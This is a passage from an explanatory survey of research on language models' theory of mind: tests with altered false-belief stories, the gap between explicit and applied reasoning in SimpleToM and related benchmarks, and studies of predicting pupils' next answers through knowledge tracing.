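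The researchers then spelled out the steps that a human reader would fill in. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised GPT-4's score to 40 per cent, still below chance. Adding that she looked and *recognised what was inside* raised it to 90 per cent. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent with the same sentence.

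Pi and colleagues checked whether the longer sentence might have helped just by putting more words between the label and the question, or by mentioning something mental. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent when Anna recognised what the label said and 56 per cent when she "visualized" the contents. Both features helped a little, but most of the gain came from stating that she recognised the ice cream.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns, because the version it solved was no closer to Kosinski's published stories than the versions it failed. That seems right, though the sentence added to the solved version nearly gives away the answer. There is more disagreement about what GPT-4 was missing. Keller and Eisenmann think it lacked knowledge of the physical world, because a model that has only read about transparent containers has more trouble inferring what people can see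 through them. Pi and colleagues count the step from looking to recognising as part of theory of mind. Their results favour this view, since GPT-4 still failed when it was told that anyone could see inside the container. It still had to infer what Anna knew from what she could see, as a model must when it judges what a reader has learned from a page in front of her.

### Reasoning models on new items

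Developers have since introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether these models do better on altered items. Ullman's stories had been online for years and might have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each of his eight principles.

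They tested five configurations: Claude with reasoning on, Claude with reasoning off, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. A right answer with sound reasoning earned two points. A nearly right answer earned one, as did an answer that the model revised when asked to explain it, and faulty reasoning earned none. The researchers then halved the points, so scores ran from 0 to 1. The table averages the two scores they report for each story. It omits 2D, which they printed without scores.

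| Item | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: see-through box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1B: cannot read the sign | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1C: a friend tells him | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1D: wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2A: transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
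| 2B: "on" instead of "in" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2C: hears about the move by phone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving out 2A and 2B, Claude averaged 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without it. It got full marks on the unaltered Sally-Anne stories in both settings, so the difference appeared only when the stories were changed. In the new 1D, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. Asked why, it changed its answer to toys, which earned half marks. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and adds little new ability. The experiment is consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because switching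 off Claude's reasoning doesn't undo its reasoning training.

Some of the lost marks may be due to flawed test items. In the new 1B, Jake wants to drive to Leiden but can't read the road sign, and one question asks which way he will turn. GPT-5 scored zero on that question, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer it.

The two stories that no configuration solved are both about a flower. In 2A, Adu puts the flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it to an aquarium. Adu comes back into the room, and the model is asked where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The expected answer is the aquarium, because he can see the flower there. In 2B, Adu puts the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, again in plain view. In its reasoning summary for 2B, Claude lists every move correctly, but then calls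 the story a "classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest.

### Familiar pattern or missing picture

That phrase suggests that Claude identified the type of story and gave the standard answer. De Haan and colleagues reprint similar evidence that Hyunwoo Kim, Melanie Sclar and their co-authors published in 2025, using a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered 100 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36 per cent of the true-belief questions. With more reasoning effort, the smaller o3-mini's score rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent on false-belief questions and fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent on true-belief questions. The full o1 model improved slightly on true-belief questions with more effort, so longer reasoning doesn't always lower that score. Still, some reasoning models seem to answer as if a character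 has a false belief, whether or not the story contains one.

A familiar pattern can't fully explain the failures on item 2B. Item 2C has the same two people, flower, chest and suitcase, and Lin again moves the flower while Adu is at school. If these details were enough to trigger the standard answer, the models should have failed 2C too, but all four reasoning configurations got full marks on it.

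De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. A person who reads 2B imagines the room and immediately sees the flower on the suitcase, whereas a language model has to work out from the words that the flower is visible. They point to one of the few mistakes the models made elsewhere in their tests. In that story, a father walks into a kitchen where a bag of flour has just exploded and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered whether he was being sarcastic, but decided that he hadn't noticed the mess.

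Item 1A also depends on seeing through something, and three of the reasoning configurations solved it perfectly. But that story states that you can see what is inside the box, whereas 2A never mentions that Adu looks at the aquarium. The models may therefore have failed to infer an unstated step, as GPT-4 did with Anna's ice cream, rather than failed to picture the scene.

The wording of the items may also contribute. Both 2A and 2B end by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, and Claude's summary for 2B treats this as the key point. The sentence is true of someone who comes home and finds his flower somewhere else, since he didn't see it being moved. But it is easy to read as saying that he doesn't know where the flower is now. The new 2C ends with the same sentence, but there Lin has phoned Adu about the move and Adu believes him, so the story explains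 how he knows. The new 2B has no such explanation, not even the remark in Ullman's version that John looks around the room. De Haan and colleagues report no human scores for their stories, so it is unclear how many people would give the expected answer.

One could tell these explanations apart by deleting the sentence from some copies of 2B, adding to others that Adu looks around, and testing both models and people on every version. The existing results can't do this because they include only one new story for each alteration. If a double space could change GPT-3.5's answer from popcorn to chocolate, two stories are weak evidence of what reasoning models cannot do. Claude's summary doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

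### Newer models, and training on the test

Published altered-item tests do not seem to cover models released in the second half of 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes leading models' performance as brittle when a test's format changes slightly. The closest recent data come from the oat-milk benchmark of Chan and colleagues, who also wrote versions with a second, distracting cue. When models had to judge whether a character's belief should change, the distractor versions lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 85.3 to 67.8 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 82.6 to 56.0, while the three students fell only from 94.3 to 90.8. But GPT-OSS-120B lost just two points and the older GPT-3.5 gained twenty, which suggests that the two sets of questions differ in more than the distractor.

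Chan and colleagues found that models are too quick to conclude that a character's belief has changed, whereas the models that failed 2B treated Adu's belief as unchanged. Neither study tested why, but both errors would make sense if models give too much weight to what the text states, such as the carton of almond milk, and too little to what the reader must infer, such as Adu noticing his own flower.

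A newer model could also pass because its developers trained it on altered stories. Ullman published eight such stories but deliberately withheld any program for generating more, because training on its output would improve a model's score without showing whether the model had learned the general rule. In *OSCTOM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) built a generator of difficult belief stories and trained a small Llama model on its output. That model scored 76 per cent on the FANToM conversations, against 0.2 per cent reported for a model trained with an earlier generator. The gain seems to carry over from generated stories to conversations, which memorising particular items would not achieve. The result doesn't show whether the model would also notice a change such as a bag being transparent.

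### What a failure proves

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answered a hundred problems such as 5 × 5 correctly but failed completely on 213 × 261, its 99 per cent success rate would not show that it had learned to multiply. The failure would suggest that it had memorised the answers to the small problems, because a general method would have worked on the large one too.

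The analogy holds only if anyone with a theory of mind would find the altered items easy, and people don't always. Strachan and colleagues gave such items to 757 people, who failed half of them. Since those people presumably have a theory of mind, failing a transparent-container story doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks one. People and models may still fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether either group had answered as if the story were the familiar version or had overlooked a physical fact such as transparency.

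Ullman later qualified the argument in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, where he and his co-authors accept that items written to trip models up may measure general reasoning as well as theory of mind. They also distinguish the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it reaches them in the same way, which participants in the dispute tend to conflate. For example, a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test of self-recognition without recognising itself. Good scores on ordinary stories suggest that a model gives the same answers as people, but failures on altered stories suggest that it doesn't reach them in the same way.

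According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that simple classifiers could identify both a character's belief and the true state of affairs from the internal activity of two small models. A model can therefore represent the two separately, whether or not it uses the distinction when it answers.

When a model explains things to people, whether its estimate of what a person knows changes with the relevant facts about them matters more than whether it reasons as humans do. Suppose a bookkeeper mentions that she renewed her shop's certificate herself last year. Most bookkeepers have never heard of certificate expiry, but a model that still explains it to her has made the clear-bag mistake, and you wouldn't see this mistake in a high average score over ordinary bookkeepers. Ullman's rule is sound here because an estimate of the individual is most useful for people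 who differ from the typical case. But the rule should apply only to items that people answer reliably, and nobody has shown that they answer 2A and 2B reliably.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to both the original and the altered benchmarks. Psychologists can learn a lot by asking a child where Sally will look, because they can assume that someone who predicts another person's behaviour will also use that prediction when deciding what to do. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models. When an opponent in rock-paper-scissors kept repeating the same move, several of the models they tested could predict that move with over 90 per cent accuracy but barely used the prediction when choosing their own.

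## From naming a person's belief to acting on it

Psychologists distinguish *explicit theory of mind*, which is saying what someone believes or knows, from *applied theory of mind*, which is using that to predict or choose an action. Some people can identify what others believe but fail to use it when predicting what they will do. Writing an explanation requires the applied kind. A model may correctly answer that a bookkeeper probably doesn't know that certificates expire, and then tell her to "renew the expired certificate" without explaining what that means.

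### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests explicit and applied theory of mind on the same stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options. The first, whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, tests explicit theory of mind. The other two, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould and whether paying would be reasonable, test applied theory of mind. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about the mould, she will pay, and paying is reasonable.

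The benchmark has 1,147 such two-sentence stories, in ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods and cheating that nobody saw. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept those that three human annotators approved on every point. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer what Mary can perceive. GPT-5 came out after the first version of the paper, and the researchers added it later. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

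| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on each question, so GPT-4o's 15.3 per cent on the last question reflects a systematic error. It usually called people unreasonable for ignoring something they had no way of knowing. Gu and colleagues reworded that question in several ways for three of the models, and none scored above 30 per cent. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three types of question.

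GPT-4o's written reasoning about another story shows how the error can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o noted the dangerous snake, concluded that the neighbour would be concerned mainly about safety, and predicted a call to animal control instead of an offer to help carry the toolbox. Its reasoning never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake. This is a clear case of the curse of knowledge, since the model would probably have answered correctly if asked what the neighbour knew.

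The near-perfect scores on the first question are less impressive than they look because, as in the faux pas test, the right answer is "no" for every story. A model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. Gu and colleagues left out stories with aware characters because a model can get those right just by describing the world as it is. But some models may well have had a habit of answering "no". Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, while the larger 3-billion-parameter version scored 62.1 per cent, and the smaller model is unlikely to have understood people better. A habit of assuming ignorance would not produce the low scores on the applied questions.

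### Unused ability or missing ability

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) considers two explanations for the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", or they may be capable of that reasoning but not use it unless prompted. A better prompt may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first calls for a better model.

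One way to investigate is to remind the model of its own answer, a technique Gu and colleagues introduced. The researcher first asks the model whether Mary is aware of the mould, then places that question and the model's answer above the question about what she will do. If the model now gets the second question right, the reminder has helped it without anyone telling it the answer.

Saxena and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models. The table shows each model's SimpleToM score in per cent, with its score after a reminder in brackets.

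| Model | Awareness | Behaviour (with reminder) | Judgement (with reminder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 (62.0) | 74.0 (85.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 (63.2) | 26.2 (34.0) |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 (74.8) | 3.1 (17.6) |

Llama's jump from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent on behaviour supports the idea that it had an ability it was not using. Its weights did not change and the reminder contained only its own answer, so it must have been able to do better than it did by default. A small adjustment to the weights before each question raised the score further, to 69.7 per cent.

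Saxena and colleagues caution that such recovery doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge it needed. With the reminder, the model no longer has to realise that Mary's ignorance is relevant, which is arguably the hard part of applied theory of mind. The reminder may also supply a fact that the model never worked out. If Llama answers "no" regardless of the story, the reminder still puts a correct statement about Mary into the prompt, because "no" is correct in every story.

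A second technique gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Before each real question, the researchers showed the models a solved example, which was always a behaviour question from the same kind of situation. Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0 per cent, but its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0, and Qwen's judgement score fell from 74.0 to 45.4. If the example had led the models to think about what Mary knows, both scores should have risen. The models seem more likely to have learned something narrower, such as which sort of answer tends to be right for behaviour questions.

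The persistent errors don't prove that an ability is missing either, because another prompt might still bring it out. The best evidence for a real limit comes from DynToM, a benchmark about beliefs that change over time. In one story, Henry, a business analyst, notices suspicious activity in a hotel lobby, learns that the guests were on a scavenger hunt, and later begins to suspect the staff. The model has to say how his belief changes over five scenes. When the models were given a table of the correct mental states in every scene, Qwen's overall score rose from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent, Llama's from 19.7 to 22.0, and GPT-oss's from 13.0 to 14.5. Random guessing would score about 14. Even when given each belief, these models usually failed to work out how the beliefs were related, which a tutor has to do whenever a student changes her mind.

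The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On OpenToM, which has longer stories about people who move each other's belongings, explicit and applied scores differed by less than nine points for all three models. On DynToM, Qwen did better on the applied questions. The gap also depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues had models write "(A)" or "(B)", and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4 per cent on judgement. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and the same model scored 74.0 on the same stories, so neither score is a reliable measure of what Qwen understands about people.

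### Larger models

Saxena and colleagues tested three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots have, and left open whether the gap persists in larger models. The gap does persist in the SimpleToM results, but reminders work much better on the larger models. With a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and its judgement score from 24.9 to 84.1. When the prompt also told it to think carefully about what each person was aware of, it averaged 97.1 per cent over the three questions. So for large models and two-sentence stories, most of the problem seems to be that the models have the ability but don't use it unprompted.

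A general instruction to think step by step helped less, and Claude's judgement score stayed below 40 per cent. Reasoning models have also had mixed results. o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did best on SimpleToM's applied questions, but the later o1 scored only 58.8 per cent on behaviour, and 60.2 with more reasoning effort. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that extra effort lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini. As the snake story suggests, this may be because a longer chain of thought helps only if it considers what the neighbour knows.

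*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and fundraising. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses from four options what a speaker believes, wants or knows. Most of the 14 models got at least 80 per cent right. In the second task, the model sees only a written profile of the speaker's mental state and has to pick the continuation that fits it. Most scored about 25 per cent or lower, no better than random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception at about 83 per cent, and an expert got all of a 20-item sample right.

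This gap looks even wider than SimpleToM's, but the second task also removes the conversation. Yadav and colleagues removed it to stop models from simply matching topics, and scores rose steadily as they restored it. A chatbot normally has access to the conversation, so the result is better evidence that most models can't work from a bare description of someone's mind than that they would misjudge a user during a chat.

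When a model predicts what someone will do, it is still only answering a question about that person. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what others know. Several AI agents share a simulated house, each with private information and a limited number of messages, and they must tell each other the right things to finish a task. Each of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, attempted every task three times. On the harder set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models correctly answered 45.0 per cent of direct questions about their partners' knowledge. The researchers attributed 93 per cent of the failures they sampled to poor coordination, such as withholding information a partner needed.

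The contrast between zero and 45.0 is somewhat unfair, because zero counts only tasks completed in all three attempts, while 45.0 is an average over single attempts. Averaged over single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 6.7 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 3.3. The hard tasks also came from a process designed to reproduce current models' failures. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 per cent of the tasks but answered only 27.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly. Riemer and colleagues had reported a similar reversal, in which a model they trained to reason adapted to its partner better than it predicted the partner's moves. So a model's score on explicit questions, good or poor, doesn't show how well it will act.

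### From better scores to conversations

If story tests measure something that matters to users, then raising a model's score should make it more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They used four techniques that other researchers had developed to improve theory-of-mind scores. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other telling it to take the user's perspective. The other two trained the model on belief stories, either by showing it the right answers or by rewarding it for reaching them (reinforcement learning, which they applied only to Llama).

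The perspective-taking prompt instructed the model to judge from the user's question whether he was a beginner, intermediate or expert, what he might have misunderstood and what information he lacked, and then to fit its answer to those judgments.

None of the techniques gave a statistically significant improvement when the models worked with simulated users on mathematics, coding or document editing. On a set of conversations about mathematics, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o led the user to the right answer 83.2 per cent of the time without any of the techniques and 82.6 per cent with the perspective-taking prompt. Results were better for emotional support, where GPT-4o's average rating on one set of counselling conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. Llama also gained a little from the perspective-taking prompt, but both kinds of training lowered its ratings for ethics.

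The researchers then recruited 100 people to talk about a problem of their own, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, a participant ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one of the two models, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. With four versions of GPT-4o, random ranking would give each an average rank of 2.5. The actual averages ran from 2.43 for the perspective-taking prompt to 2.56, with the ordinary model at 2.53. The differences were not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). A study of this size could miss a small preference but would probably have detected a large one.

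Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on one set of theory-of-mind stories from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent but brought no visible benefit to the people using it. This version did slightly worse than ordinary Llama on the mathematics, physics and moral questions, and participants put it first only 11.3 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for ordinary Llama. The techniques improved GPT-4o's theory of mind much less. Its score on another set of stories, rewritten so that the reader was a character, rose only from 49.0 to between 50.7 and 52.0 per cent, which is too small a gain to expect much change in conversation.

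Gong and colleagues suggest that emotional support depends on responding to feelings, while work on a task also requires understanding what the user knows and how far they have got. If so, the techniques failed where the user's knowledge matters most. But the tests were not very sensitive to this understanding. A simulated user can solve a physics problem even if the explanation was a poor fit, and the human participants were seeking emotional support, so the study doesn't show whether people notice when an explanation fits what they know.

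The prompt's failure to help is also harder to interpret than the success of reminders on SimpleToM. Reminding a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould works because the reminder is true. GPT-3.5 was usually wrong about who was aware, and reminding it of its own answers raised its score on behaviour only from 7.6 to 12.2 per cent. Similarly, a model that writes down "beginner" before replying to the bookkeeper won't help her by doing so if she isn't a beginner.

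A high theory-of-mind score is therefore weak evidence that a model will explain things well to a particular person, even if the test includes applied questions. The model also has to estimate correctly what that person knows, without a story that states it, and adjust its reply to fit. Gong and colleagues measured only the end result. They didn't check the model's estimates of what its users knew, and because the users were simulated, they had no real knowledge to compare with those estimates.

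## Predicting a student's next answer from past answers

School records let researchers check a model's estimates against real pupils' knowledge, which Gong and colleagues could not do with simulated users. Online practice platforms store pupils' answers in order, so a researcher can give a program a pupil's first fifty answers, have it predict whether she will get the fifty-first question right, and compare the prediction with her actual answer.

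Predicting a student's next answer is the strictest available test of inference about an individual. The student is a real person who forgets and guesses, and the prediction is checked against her actual answer, not anyone's opinion of her. The records also contain other pupils' answers to the same questions, so researchers can work out how well a guess would have scored without any information about her. However, almost all the evidence comes from school mathematics, and most platforms recorded only whether an answer was right.

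*Knowledge tracing* is the task of predicting a student's next answer from past answers. Statistical programs were doing it decades before chatbots existed, and language models have to compete with those programs and their successors.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the classic method in 1995. It treats a skill, such as dividing by a fraction, as something a pupil either has or hasn't mastered, and keeps a running probability that she has. Each skill has four parameters: the probabilities that a pupil has mastered it at the start, learns it at any given practice opportunity, slips (gets a question wrong despite having mastered it), and guesses right without having mastered it.

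Suppose the program estimates a 0.4 probability that a pupil called Maya has mastered a skill, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. She could get the next question right in two ways. She may have mastered the skill and not slipped (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), or she may not have mastered it and guessed correctly (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability of a right answer is therefore 0.48. If she answers correctly, the mastery estimate rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. If she gets it wrong, the two possibilities are a slip (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) and a failed guess (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), so the estimate falls to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08.

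The program then allows for the chance that Maya learned the skill from the attempt. With a learning probability of 0.1, it adds a tenth of the probability that she hadn't already mastered it. This raises the estimated probability of mastery from 0.75 to 0.775 if she answered correctly, and from 0.08 to 0.17 if she didn't. Using these estimates, the program predicts that she has a 74 per cent chance of getting a similar question right if she got the last one right, and a 32 per cent chance if she didn't.

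Even someone who knew whether Maya had mastered the skill would mispredict one in ten of her answers if she had, and one in five if she hadn't, so an accuracy between 70% and 80% can be a good result.

### Difficulty, discrimination and neural networks

In its basic form, Bayesian tracing treats all questions on a skill as equally hard. *Item response theory*, the statistical framework behind much of modern educational testing, gives each question parameters of its own. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person of ability θ answers correctly is

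P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share a scale on which the average person is usually at 0. When a person's ability equals the difficulty, the formula gives exactly 0.5, so the difficulty is the ability at which someone has an even chance. With a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, an average pupil has a 50 per cent chance and a pupil at ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance. If the difficulty rises to 1, their chances fall to 27 and 50 per cent.

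Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. Suppose one pupil's ability is a point above a question's difficulty and another's is a point below it. If the discrimination is 2, their chances of a right answer are 88 and 12 per cent, a ratio of more than seven to one. If it is 0.2, their chances are 55 and 45 per cent, so a right answer is very weak evidence of which pupil gave it. Questions with high discrimination are therefore more useful to a tutor who wants to find out what someone knows.

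*Deep knowledge tracing*, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces hand-written update rules with a neural network trained on many pupils' records. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. Its data cover 149 skills, with two codes per skill, making 298 in total. A wrong answer on skill 12 is coded as 12, and a right one as 12 + 149 = 161. The network reads a pupil's codes in order, updates an internal summary of 128 numbers after each, and outputs a probability of success for every skill. It can learn that pupils who manage fractions tend to manage ratios too, a connection that basic Bayesian tracing does not model. However, the 128 numbers are hard to interpret.

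### The Eedi comparison

Language models start out knowing a lot of mathematics but with no training in predicting a pupil's next answer. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, tested how well they do it, using data from 1,600 pupils on an online learning platform. Each predictor saw a pupil's first ten answers and then predicted the next forty one at a time, with the record growing after each one. The specialised models had been trained on data from 12,800 other pupils. One language model, Llama-1B, was tested both with and without *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the task.

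| Predictor | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing model that also uses question text | 72.8 | 0.674 |
| SAKT, a tracing model with an attention mechanism | 72.7 | 0.669 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8 | 0.650 |
| Llama-1B, fine-tuned | 71.0 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6 | 0.579 |
| Llama-1B, not fine-tuned | 33.5 | 0.251 |

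No untuned language model beat the no-information guess, which scored 66.5 per cent. The specialised models were also cheaper, at under $2 a year for 100,000 pupils, compared with $1,230 to $24,741 for the language models.

Three of the four authors work for Eedi, a company that runs a mathematics platform, and the model at the top of the table is their own, which is a reason to check which language models they compared it with. Those models were small, cheap and well behind the best available in early 2026. The weakest, Llama-1B, often failed to reply in the required format, and both its scores exactly match those of a program that always predicts "incorrect". Gemini's rate limits restricted at least the cost measurement, and apparently the whole test, to 200 pupils.

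The specialised models also had the advantage of training on 512,000 answers to almost the same set of questions, so they could learn which questions most people get wrong. The untuned language models had to estimate a question's difficulty from its wording. Some of the specialised models' lead must therefore come from information about the questions rather than the pupils.

It is hard to say how much the specialised models gain from inferring what individual pupils know, because the baseline is probably weaker than it sounds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe it as predicting each question's average result. But its score of 66.5 per cent is exactly the share of correct answers in the test data, so a program that always predicted "correct" would score the same. Some of the 4,104 questions must be ones that most pupils fail, so predicting from each question's average should score higher,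 as it did in the made-up class of 20 pupils (74 per cent against 66). If the real difference were close to that large, little of the specialised models' 73 per cent would come from what they had inferred about individuals.

GPT-4o-mini predicted better than its accuracy suggests. As in that class, always predicting "correct" gives a macro-F1 of about 0.40 and random guessing at most about 0.50, so its 0.579 reflects some information about which questions pupils failed. Its accuracy and macro-F1 together imply that it predicted failure far too often, on slightly more than half of the questions, when pupils failed only a third.

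### FoundationalASSIST

Older school datasets suit language models poorly because they contain only code numbers, and a model can't reason about why a pupil might struggle with a problem without knowing what the problem is. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that includes the full wording of the questions and what the pupils wrote. It holds 1.7 million answers that 5,000 pupils gave to 3,395 problems on the ASSISTments practice platform between 2019 and 2024, an average of 344 answers per pupil. In one problem, a batch of spice mix needs three quarters of a cup of chilli powder, and the pupil has to work out how many batches nine cups will make. The right answer is 12, and a pupil who wrote 27 had probably multiplied 9 by 3.

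The researchers tested four open-weight models on 500 of these pupils. Each model read everything a pupil had done so far, including timestamps and hints, and predicted whether she would get the next problem right. Each model made about 27,700 predictions, starting after each pupil's first 50 answers. In a separate task, the models compared pairs of problems and chose the one with the higher discrimination. All figures are percentages of correct responses.

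| Model | All answers | Answers pupils got right | Answers pupils got wrong | Which problem discriminates better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2 | 68.2 | 43.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning version | 55.8 | 63.6 | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, ordinary version | 54.0 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.3 | 85.4 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| No-information guess | 51.3 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

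The best model scored only about five points higher than always predicting "correct". Llama correctly predicted 85.4 per cent of the right answers but only 12.6 per cent of the wrong ones, so it predicted success about as often on problems pupils failed as on problems they solved. (These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 50 per cent, slightly below the 52.3 per cent that Worden and colleagues report.) Llama's predictions were close to worthless, and a tutor that relied on them would rarely notice that a pupil was struggling.

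These scores look worse than they would in a classroom because of how the researchers chose the test answers. They took the first right answer and the first wrong one from each run of ten, if there were both. A strong pupil therefore contributes nearly as many wrong answers as a weak one, so a model gains almost nothing from correctly inferring that Maya is strong and her classmate Tom is weak. It has to predict *which* problems Maya will miss. That is harder than judging her overall level and arguably matters more for explaining things to her, but in most other studies both abilities raise the score. Nobody ran a trained tracing model on this sample, so it isn't clear what a good score would be.

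The predictions also didn't improve with longer answer histories, which the sampling doesn't explain. The researchers compared predictions made after 50 earlier answers with predictions made after as many as 400, using *AUC*, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four models stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 however long the history was. A longer record should reveal more about which skills a student lacks, so this lack of improvement is what one would expect if the models' predictions depended mostly on the problem and hardly on the student.

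The models also had to predict the exact answer each pupil would give, and got between 35.5 and 44.3 per cent right. On fill-in-the-blank problems, where random guessing would score nearly zero, they got between 39.4 and 49.9 per cent right. However, the prompt included the correct answer, and all four models did worse overall than if they had simply repeated it every time. That would have scored at least 51.3 per cent, because that many pupils were right. When the pupil's answer was wrong, the models predicted it between 3.7 and 13.5 per cent of the time.

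All four models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when judging discrimination, meaning how well a problem separates strong pupils from weak ones, although they could often tell which of two problems was harder. GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest, and its score fell further, to 23.9 per cent, on pairs with a larger difference in discrimination. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that low, since reversing the model's answers would give 76 per cent. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models treat harder problems as more revealing. But a problem that nearly everyone fails reveals little, because strong and weak pupils get the same result. A chatbot that made this mistake when testing what the bookkeeper knows about web security might ask her something only a specialist could answer, and her failure to answer would reveal almost nothing about what she does know.

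### Training language models on pupils' answers

An untuned language model lacks data on how thousands of pupils did on the same exercises, so researchers have tried fine-tuning models on such records. Hooshyar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the records of 5,784 ASSISTments pupils and tested it on 724 others. The input included skill names, quiz numbers and whether each earlier answer was right, but no question text. Fine-tuning raised the model's AUC from 0.69 to 0.77, while deep knowledge tracing reached 0.83. Fine-tuning took nearly 198 hours on two high-end processors, compared with 51 seconds on a modest one for the tracing model.

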